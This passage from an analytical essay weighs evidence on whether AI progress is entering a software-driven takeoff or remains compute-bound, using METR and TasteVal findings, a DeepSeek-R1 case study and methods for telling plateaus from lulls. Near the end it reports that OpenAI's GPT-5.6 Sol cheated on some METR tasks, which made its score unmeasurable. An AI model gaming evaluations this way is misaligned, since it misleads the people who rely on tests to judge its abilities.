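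Kaplan's account also makes it harder to attribute recent gains to methods that help only in ever larger training runs. It therefore counts against the version of compute-bound progress in which the size of those runs determines how fast progress goes. It counts much less against the version in which experiments determine the speed, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

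*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, measured how efficiently Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. It used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which suggests that the best models were well below the leading experts less than a year earlier.

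If the result held across a whole company, better judgment would raise the limit that scarce chips place on research as much as having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. If AI judgment kept improving at the recent rate, the effect would be equivalent to a 16-fold increase in chips every year, much faster than anyone could build them. That trend must eventually end, because nobody can do better than choosing the ideal experiment every time. The result also comes from only eight tasks, and good choices on small problems may not carry over to frontier training runs, so TasteVal is only weak evidence for a takeoff.

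The strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would prevent more. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 can't fully explain the acceleration, because it falls within the comparison period.

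In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares the findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be automation rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. The threshold is a good signpost for AI-driven acceleration because the requirement about the cause excludes the main alternative explanation.

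A single doubling in the pace of research is not a takeoff, because research might then stop accelerating if labour substitutes poorly for compute. When ρ is −1, research can at most double in speed. A further doubling during 2027 without a matching surge in compute would be much harder to reconcile with compute-bound progress. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

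The table gives rough judgments of how likely each reading was by late 2026 if AI was early in a takeoff, and how likely it was if progress was compute-bound.

| Reading | Takeoff | Compute-bound | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents double their completion rate in seven months | 0.60 | 0.55 | Takeoff, 1.1 to 1 |
| Google DeepMind's capability index rises steadily | 0.50 | 0.75 | Compute-bound, 1.5 to 1 |
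| Google DeepMind's chief credits self-improvement | 0.60 | 0.50 | Takeoff, 1.2 to 1 |
| Anthropic says algorithms drove most recent gains | 0.60 | 0.45 | Takeoff, 1.3 to 1 |
| Claude beats experts at using experimental compute | 0.45 | 0.30 | Takeoff, 1.5 to 1 |
| METR finds that progress at Anthropic has doubled, mostly because of AI | 0.40 | 0.20 | Takeoff, 2 to 1 |

Multiplying the ratios gives about 3.5 to 1 in favor of a takeoff, which is too high because three of the six readings concern Anthropic or its models and may reflect the same advance. A ratio of about 2 to 1 seems more reasonable. An analyst who began with a probability of 0.3 for a takeoff and 0.5 for compute-bound progress should now consider a takeoff slightly more likely than compute-bound progress. More than half of the total weight comes from METR's assessment, so she should readily change her mind if later evidence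 contradicts that assessment.

### Measures inside the companies

Better evidence would have to come from company records. Toner and colleagues list seven things to track there and mark three as especially valuable: the size of the tasks companies delegate to AI, how fast training methods improve, and what researchers observe. The other four are how companies divide research spending, whom they hire, which new tasks people take on, and how far the best internal model is ahead of the public one.

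*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 metrics. Ten track how much research AI has automated, which should increase in both futures. Several others concern human oversight and matter more for safety than for telling the futures apart. The table shows how some of the measures on the two lists should behave in each future.

| Measure | Takeoff | Compute-bound | What could mislead |
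|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed capability | Falls faster and faster | Falls faster only if research gets chips faster | Growth in research compute |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Rises | Rises | Changes in chip prices or salaries |
| Experiments' share of research spending, compared with staff and AI agents | Changes little or falls | Rises steeply as agents get cheaper | Temporary shortages of chips |
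| Number of human researchers | Eventually falls | May also fall | Hiring for new products |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | Probably widens | Changes less | Delays for safety testing |

The third measure deserves more attention than it has received. Chan and colleagues propose reporting compute as a share of research spending, but that figure combines the chips that run AI researchers with the chips that run their experiments. Companies should divide chips between these uses differently in the two futures. If experiments are the bottleneck, cheaper AI researchers are worth little without more experiments, so experiments should take up a growing share of the compute budget. If AI researchers can replace experiments, companies should keep spending heavily on AI researchers even as each one gets cheaper. Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how compute is distributed across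 research activities, which would supply most of the necessary data.

Companies could also measure efficiency much more accurately than outsiders, because they know how much compute their models used and can compare old and new training methods under the same conditions. Toner and colleagues report that some companies have begun to track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed training loss, a measure of the model's errors during training. Publishing these figures every quarter, along with the growth in research compute, would probably help distinguish software-driven from compute-bound progress better than any benchmark.

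Companies currently decide how much of this data outsiders see. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals, while independent groups estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the start of a takeoff. If the pace doubled at one of five equally large companies, the average would rise by only 20 per cent.

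Toner and colleagues found that new transparency rules in California and the European Union did little to reveal how far companies had automated AI research. They suggest giving governments detailed figures and the public a more general account. Some participants with government experience said that firms already shared information willingly in private, so legal requirements might make them more guarded. Disclosure would not settle how to respond. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that companies reporting such metrics have not said what values would make them limit automation.

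Outside access to the most advanced AI systems may shrink as evidence about them becomes more important. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. Many pointed out that releasing such a system would help competitors and use up chips needed for research. Others thought companies would have to sell their best models to satisfy investors. If the majority is right, tests of public models will increasingly understate the capabilities of the systems doing the research, and a steady trend in public models will be weaker evidence against a takeoff than it is now.

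## The release of DeepSeek-R1 as a test case

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests and seemed to have cost very little to train. NBC DFW reported that the company's app went to the top of Apple's App Store. On 27 January, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell about 17 per cent. Some people concluded that better algorithms were making compute less important, which would support a software-driven takeoff. Others saw the release as an ordinary continuation of an old trend, or as a sign that compute still limited progress. Later events have made some of these interpretations much less plausible.

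### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek built R1 in two stages. It first trained a general language model, V3, which it released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. Engineers call this design a *mixture of experts*.

The company then used *reinforcement learning* to teach V3 to reason. The model attempted mathematics, coding and logic problems many times, and the training procedure rewarded correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, describes an early version called R1-Zero that learned without human-written examples of reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. For R1, DeepSeek added some examples and further training, mainly to make the reasoning readable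 and improve the model's performance on other tasks.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider Polyglot (coding in several languages) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 is hard to access in mainland China. R1 equalled o1 in competition mathematics but did far worse on tests of factual knowledge. Where R1 matched o1, it did so about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024.

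### What the cost figures covered

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. The report states that this excludes earlier research and trial experiments. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" for that reason, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

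DeepSeek did not publish the cost of R1's own training until September 2025, when the paper appeared in *Nature*. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, the final R1 took 41,000 and preparing training examples took 5,000, for a total of about $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that this came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Other coverage was less careful. A Reuters story on CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, gave the training time as 80 hours on 512 chips, which leaves out the 198 hours spent on R1-Zero. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000, which covers only the second stage of one model, with a forecast of $100 billion for the entire cost of a much larger future one.

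The company also owned many more chips than it used for the final runs. Two days after Nvidia's fall, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay citing reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. If the reports were right, the chips could in principle have completed V3's final run in under two and a half days, which left a great deal of capacity for experiments.

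Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used. In 2022 the United States banned exports of Nvidia's H100 and A100 chips to China, and Nvidia then designed the less powerful H800 for that market. American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

### Four readings of the release

**A leap in algorithms.** *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, which took about eleven times as many chip-hours (30.84 million) on better chips and performed no better. The paper concludes that improved algorithms could keep raising capabilities even if compute stopped growing. But Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also about eleven times as many as V3, so V3's mixture-of-experts design could explain most of the difference in chip-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws,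 and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported figure. V3 was therefore very efficient, but existing theory could explain its efficiency.

V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was already falling about fourfold a year. V3 arrived roughly a year after the American models it resembled, and he judged it about a factor of two worse on the scaling curve, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on the comparable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost roughly four to nine times less.

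Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor, and he was arguing for tighter export controls. His claim was also hard to refute, because nobody can measure algorithmic progress precisely. By the same calculation, Epoch AI's range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year would make any saving between 4-fold and 100-fold normal.

Statements by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, suggest that compute still limits the company. Before the release, he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He repeated the point in July 2026, when *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reported his view that China was 6 to 18 months behind the US, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent. Liang knows better than outsiders what holds his company back, but he would also want more chips in a takeoff.

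On the **fast following** reading, DeepSeek reproduced something that OpenAI had already shown to be possible. Amodei thought so, and researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had also trained R1 on their models' outputs, a technique called *distillation*. DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, though its paper acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told *Scientific American* that he could not be completely sure R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the method worked without them. OpenAI also showed users only o1's final answers, so its full reasoning was not available to copy.

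For each description, the table gives rough judgments of how likely a matching event was by January 2025 if the world was heading for a takeoff, and how likely it was if progress was compute-bound.

| Reading | What happened, if it is right | Takeoff | Compute-bound | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap in algorithms | A company with few chips gets far ahead of the efficiency trend | 0.06 | 0.02 | Takeoff, 3 to 1 |
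| Existing trend | Costs fall at the usual rate, and a Chinese company shows it first | 0.30 | 0.30 | Neither |
| Compute still binds | A company nearly catches up, and its founder says that chips hold it back | 0.40 | 0.50 | Compute-bound, 1.25 to 1 |
| Fast following | A company cheaply reproduces a rival's announced result | 0.70 | 0.65 | Takeoff, 1.1 to 1 |

The descriptions overlap, so an analyst can't multiply the ratios. But she can treat a leap and fast following as alternative explanations of the release and add their probabilities. The sums are 0.76 in a takeoff and 0.67 under compute-bound progress, a ratio of only 1.13 to 1. An analyst who assumed a leap would have updated by 3 to 1, even though that explanation was improbable in both futures.

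### Matching a result and reaching it first

Much of the commentary failed to distinguish a follower cheaply matching a known result from a laboratory with few chips reaching an important result first.

Matching an existing model is cheap in almost any scenario, because the follower knows that the goal is achievable and can skip some of the approaches that failed. Reasoning training was also so new in January 2025 that, according to Amodei, spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. R1's training cost of $294,000 falls within that range. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point" at which several companies could build good reasoning models, and predicted that it would pass as spending rose.

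If a laboratory with a small fraction of the leaders' compute reached a major new capability first, that would be much better evidence that good ideas can replace experiments. Suppose the chance of this happening within two years is 0.30 in a takeoff and 0.10 under compute-bound progress. Its occurrence would then favour a takeoff by 3 to 1.

R1-Zero comes closest to qualifying as a discriminating indicator. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the LessWrong copy of Amodei's essay, said the team behind a reasoning benchmark considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. R1-Zero showed publicly that rewards for correct answers could produce strong reasoning without human examples. The commenter asked whether the big laboratories already knew this. Outsiders couldn't tell, because OpenAI had not published its method.

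DeepSeek has a stronger claim to have led in saving memory. Before V3, it had introduced a way to compress the data that a model keeps in memory while it works through a long text. Amodei, who had good reason to play down DeepSeek's achievements, called this work particularly innovative. In *The AI Race Just Got Awkward*, the anonymous blogger insufferable.dev (2026) calculates that the company's latest small model needs about 437 times less of this memory than its first model did, and says that Western companies have adopted the methods. A shortage of chips gives engineers a strong reason to look for such savings, so this is some evidence that labour can replace compute. But saving memory mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper to use, and DeepSeek was probably never as short of chips as the headlines implied.

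### The record since

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model the centre had evaluated, but it performed only about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the centre's combined scale, V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task were about one-twelfth those of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5.

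The size of the gap depended heavily on the test. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 per cent for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. However, *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek's technical paper put the model three to six months behind, and suggests that the American lead of about seven months may be widening.

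China Daily, a Chinese state media outlet, reported in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the performance gap had shrunk to a record low of about 3 per cent. A month later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said the lag could be as long as nine months. Both could be true, since models with similar scores on saturated tests can still differ on harder ones. A lag in months on unpublished tests is the better indicator.

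In January 2025 Amodei had described V3 as close to American models that were seven to ten months older. If his estimate and CAISI's are comparable, DeepSeek's lag changed little in 16 months. That counts against a leap in algorithms, which should have let the company keep closing the gap. It is weaker evidence on whether compute was the limit, because followers can learn from published work and rivals' outputs. *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题*, a Chinese business commentary (巨潮WAVE, 2026), claims that Meta alone has more computing power than all of China's AI companies together, and that DeepSeek and others depend on distillation to cut costs. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation, the lag could grow for reasons largely unrelated to chips.

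GPT-5.5 equalled or beat V4 Pro on all nine of CAISI's benchmarks, so those results give no sign that DeepSeek reached a new capability first. Under the probabilities suggested earlier, two years in which no laboratory with few chips reached a new capability first would favour compute-bound progress by 0.90 to 0.70, or about 1.3 to 1.

Even this modest inference depends on the Chinese companies having been restricted to older chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) examined the published parameters of models from DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies. Six models released since April 2026 contained numerical patterns that match Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts. The patterns show how the companies created the models' starting values. They are evidence, though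 not proof, that the companies also trained the models on Blackwell chips.

DeepSeek remained cheap to run, though not spectacularly so. CAISI compared the cost of running V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. V4 Pro cost less on five, and the differences ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. These figures exclude training costs.

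Demand for compute did not fall, although the investors who sold Nvidia's shares had assumed that the industry would need fewer chips if each model did. Forecasts had the largest American technology firms roughly doubling their capital investments in 2026. Amodei had predicted that companies would use any savings to train better models for the same money or more. DeepSeek did something similar with V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. But growing demand fits both a takeoff and compute-bound progress.

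### Indicators that would have separated the readings

In January 2025, an analyst could have written down what to expect over the next 18 months under each reading of the release. The existing-trend and fast-following readings share a column because their predictions are largely the same.

| Indicator | Leap in algorithms | Trend or fast following | Compute still binds | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
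| DeepSeek's lag on unpublished tests | Disappears | Stays at several months | Grows as rivals add chips | About eight months in April 2026, perhaps growing |
| Major capabilities first reached with few chips | Several | Few or none | Almost none | None in CAISI's results |
| Size of DeepSeek's models | Need not grow | Grows | Grows as far as chips allow | More than doubled |

The first indicator would have been the most useful, and it needed only a fixed set of tests that developers could not see. The results best fit the fast-following scenario. They would also fit the compute-limit scenario if distillation was making up for a growing shortage of chips, so the analyst would also have needed to track access to rivals' outputs.

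The indicators that moved markets were much weaker. V3's training cost was informative only when compared with the cost of other companies' final training runs, but many people compared it with those companies' total spending. The app may have been popular more for its design than for its abilities, since Amodei suspected that people liked being able to read the model's reasoning. Nvidia's share price reflected what investors believed about the release, so citing its fall as further evidence of a breakthrough counted the same news twice.

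The supplement to the *Nature* paper, published eight months later, contained a more useful detail. DeepSeek had first tried its training method on a model with 30 billion parameters, and the promising results gave it the confidence to use the method on V3, which is 22 times larger. CTV News treated this passage as an admission that the company owned A100 chips. The passage also describes a finding from a small experiment that held in a much larger model, which is one of the signs of a possible takeoff discussed earlier. If a success like this had a probability of 0.60 in a takeoff and 0.45 under compute-bound progress, it would favour a takeoff by 1.3 to 1, which is weak evidence but stronger than the price of the final run provided.

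## Telling a plateau from a temporary lull

Progress on long software tasks seemed to slow between April and November 2025. In April, METR added OpenAI's o3 to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. By 19 November, the longest horizon listed was 2 hours 42 minutes. That was less than one doubling in seven months, although horizons had recently been doubling about every four. The apparent slowdown disappeared in December, when METR added Claude Opus 4.5 at almost five hours.

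A flat stretch like this could be noise, the start of a plateau, or a lull, meaning a pause of some months before the earlier pace resumes. Waiting for more scores eventually rules out noise, but it helps much less in telling a lull from a plateau. Distinguishing those two requires evidence about why progress stopped.

### Two measures of the trend

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people complete each task against the clock, or experts estimate how long it would take. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and researchers fit a curve to the results:

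chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, β is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the task suite that METR used for most of 2026 gives a doubling time for h of 129 days since 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 104 to 158 days.

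The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent each time. It also found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that inflates every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but other errors affect one model more than the rest. In a March analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because of a handful of research-engineering tasks. That is three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress.

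The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through most of the easy range in 2024, which should have made progress look slower in 2025. But *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The unevenness of the scale therefore can't easily explain the faster pace in 2025.

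Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* draws on many benchmarks, so a single saturated test distorts it less. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method that also gives the probability that one model is better than another. That probability is 99 per cent for Astra over Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72 per cent for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. A small new record, or a few months without one, may therefore be a misleading sign of whether models are still improving.

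Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say AI is "hitting the wall" without a scale on which each additional point means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. This objection is a good reason to distrust claims of a modest slowdown. It matters less for claims of a complete stop, because scores should stay flat on any reasonable scale if new models are no better than old ones.

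### How long a flat stretch must last

Suppose horizons double every four months and one frontier score has a standard error of 0.75 doublings. That error is realistic for the longest horizons. The 95 per cent intervals that Metavert lists imply standard errors of about 0.9 doublings for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.7 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. For models with shorter horizons, the implied errors are only 0.4 to 0.5 doublings.

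If progress stops, the shortfall grows by one doubling every four months. If d is the shortfall divided by the standard error and errors are bell-shaped, a score exactly at the old level favours "stopped" over "continuing" by e^(d²/2) to 1. This ratio is also typical when progress has stopped, because it corresponds to the average weight of evidence in that case.

| Months since progress stopped | Shortfall, in doublings | d | Typical likelihood ratio for "stopped" | Chance that the score favours "continuing" |
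|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.6 | 31% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2 | 7 | 16% |
| 9 | 2.25 | 3 | 90 | 7% |

An analyst who initially put the chance that progress had stopped at 5 per cent would typically raise it to 8 per cent after three months, 28 per cent after six and 83 per cent after nine. Most commentary on a disappointing season of releases appears in the first three months, when the scores barely help to distinguish a plateau from a temporary lull.

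The table is optimistic because it assumes she knows the old level exactly. If she compares two noisy scores with independent errors, the ratios fall to 1.3, 2.7 and 9.5. A partial slowdown also takes longer to detect. If the pace halves, the ratio takes 18 months to reach 90.

In November 2025, the readings favoured a complete stop over the four-month trend by about 1.3 to 1, and a return to the older trend of doubling every seven months by about 2 to 1. An analyst who updated by those amounts would have had little to correct in December.

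If she also allows for a lull, she might start with probabilities of 0.03 for a plateau, 0.12 for a lull lasting at least nine months and 0.85 for continued progress. Nine months of flat scores typically change these to 0.19, 0.75 and 0.06. She can then be fairly sure that progress has stopped, at least for now, but a lull is still four times as likely as a plateau because both predict the same flat scores.

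Waiting eventually helps to tell the two apart, because lulls end. If half of the remaining lulls ended every six months, one more flat year would favour a plateau over a lull by 4 to 1, and two flat years would favour it by 16 to 1. Because scores are noisy, an analyst would also need several months of data after a lull ended to see the recovery, and by then the answer would be much less useful for planning.

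### Curves with a ceiling

It might seem possible to see a plateau coming by fitting an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. In the simplest version,

level = trend × ceiling ÷ (trend + ceiling)

where "trend" is the exponential that would continue if there were no ceiling. The table shows how far the S-curve has fallen below that exponential at each stage.

| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Shortfall, in doublings | Present growth rate, compared with the original |
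|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 90% |
| 25% | 0.42 | 75% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 10% |

A model with a horizon of 12 hours would be at 10 per cent of a 120-hour ceiling. It would fall short of the exponential trend by a fifth of the error in one score, so an exponential and a curve that levels off would fit almost equally well. Using every earlier score helps less than one might expect, because a slightly slower exponential can account for most of the difference. But if horizons were doubling every four months before the ceiling began to slow them, later models would reach half the ceiling only 13 months after that.

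METR does not fit an S-curve to its data because, with only the left side of the curve, small changes in the scores produce very different ceilings. It also sees no sign of slowing in the data, which is evidence against a ceiling close to the present level but is not evidence either way about one a hundred times higher. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect limits of some kind to turn accelerating growth into an S-curve eventually, but say that nobody knows when those limits will start to matter.

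Each method of improving AI may also follow its own S-curve. If a second method takes off as the first levels off, their combined progress can look like one steady exponential. If the second starts a year late, observers see a lull. The shape of the first curve contains no information about when the second will begin.

### What each cause would look like

The cause of a stall is usually a better guide to its length than the scores are.

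| Cause | Expected reading if it is lasting | Expected reading if it is passing |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to training | At several companies, each tenfold increase in training compute brings smaller gains, even on new tests and after further training | One company's large run disappoints, and better data or further training recovers most of the gain |
| Scarce compute or power | Chip deliveries and power connections stay flat after a new generation of chips arrives | Deliveries dip between generations while factories and power plants under construction keep growing |
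| Falling investment | Customers stop paying extra for newer models, and research budgets shrink for several years | Budgets fall in a financial downturn while sales of the newest models keep growing |
| No new methods | Methods that work in small experiments repeatedly fail in large ones, across many groups | A new method already works on small models or a narrow set of tasks, and companies have barely begun to scale it up |

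Suppose nine flat months have left the analyst at 0.19 for a plateau, 0.75 for a lull and 0.06 for continued progress. She then learns that chip deliveries recovered six months ago and that several companies have trained larger models on the new chips without improving their scores. If this has a probability of 0.60 in a plateau and 0.10 otherwise, her probability of a plateau rises to 0.58. (These numbers are invented.)

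The supply of compute shows no sign of stalling so far. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations. Chip counts can also understate supply. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

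A fall in investment would probably slow progress without stopping it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these produce an 11-fold yearly increase in *effective compute*, the amount of hardware needed to do the same work without better algorithms. If investment stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. Assuming that each tenfold increase brings the same gain in capability, progress would continue at about 62 per cent of its former pace, and a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about six and a half months. The true slowdown would be larger, since a company with less money would also run fewer experiments. Even so, completely flat scores after a modest cut in spending would suggest that something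 else had gone wrong.

Some slowdowns are predictable from their cause. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending on reasoning training, as they did in early 2025, once it takes up a large share of their compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Such a slowdown would last, because reasoning training could then grow only as fast as total compute, but progress would continue on a slower trend rather than plateau.

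A shortage of new methods is the hardest cause to judge, because good ones are rare even in normal times. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, suggests in its slow scenario that advances as important as reasoning models come only every few years. If such advances arrive at random, once every three years on average, the chance of seeing none in a given two-year period is about 50 per cent. Two years without one would therefore be weak evidence that researchers had run out of ideas.

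### Stalls in the tests and the release calendar

Scores can also flatten while AI keeps improving. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench. A later model can gain at most two points on any of these benchmarks, however capable it is.

Time-horizon measurements had a similar problem in 2026. METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Metavert notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. When Metavert read METR's page on 6 October, the last logged update was from 8 May. An analyst who mistook those five months without a higher score for five months of no growth would have updated towards a plateau by about 4 to 1, although nobody had published a measurement that could show either a stall or an advance.

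OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, during the gap, but Metavert reports that METR could not produce a reliable horizon for it because it cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs and more than 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, the equivalent of 18 months of progress. A change in how METR scores cheating could therefore create the appearance of a long stall or hide a real one.

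Other evidence suggested that progress was continuing. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. When a familiar measure levels off, the first thing to check is whether new models still beat old ones on tasks that neither has mastered.

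If one company delays releasing a finished model because of safety testing or a lack of chips, its rivals should keep improving, and its own staff should already be using the better model. If progress has stalled instead, new models trained with more compute should fail to beat the old ones at several companies at once. In the spring of 2026, according to Metavert, METR estimated that the best public model had a time horizon of about 12 hours and thought that the companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. That lead was equal to at least seven weeks of progress, so release decisions alone could have caused a short flat stretch in public scores.

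### The slowdown reports of 2024 and 2025

Late in 2024, a series of articles suggested that AI had "hit a wall". *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* responded with a slow scenario, a fast one, and a list of signs to tell them apart. In the slow scenario, the articles were partly right. Larger models and more training data, which had driven progress from 2018 to 2023, would bring much smaller gains, and reasoning models would improve mainly on tidy problems with clear answers. The fast scenario required progress on reasoning to continue and spread to messier work, data-centre spending to keep growing geometrically, and about one major breakthrough a year.

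The articles may have been right about larger models. By August 2025, as Greenblatt observed, companies had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's without any very large jump in ability. But even if larger models had reached a lasting limit, progress did not plateau, because reasoning training was already working. In December 2024, OpenAI publicly announced that o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score from about 2 to about 25 per cent. If such a jump from a new method had a probability of 0.05 at the start of a plateau and 0.40 during a temporary lull, it would have favoured a lull by 8 to 1.

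GPT-5 prompted a second round of doubts in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion, listed GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. GPT-5 was 0.57 doublings ahead of o3 after almost four months, while the four-month trend predicted 0.92. With an error of 0.75 doublings, this result favours "continuing" over "stopped" by 1.2 to 1, which is very weak evidence against a plateau.

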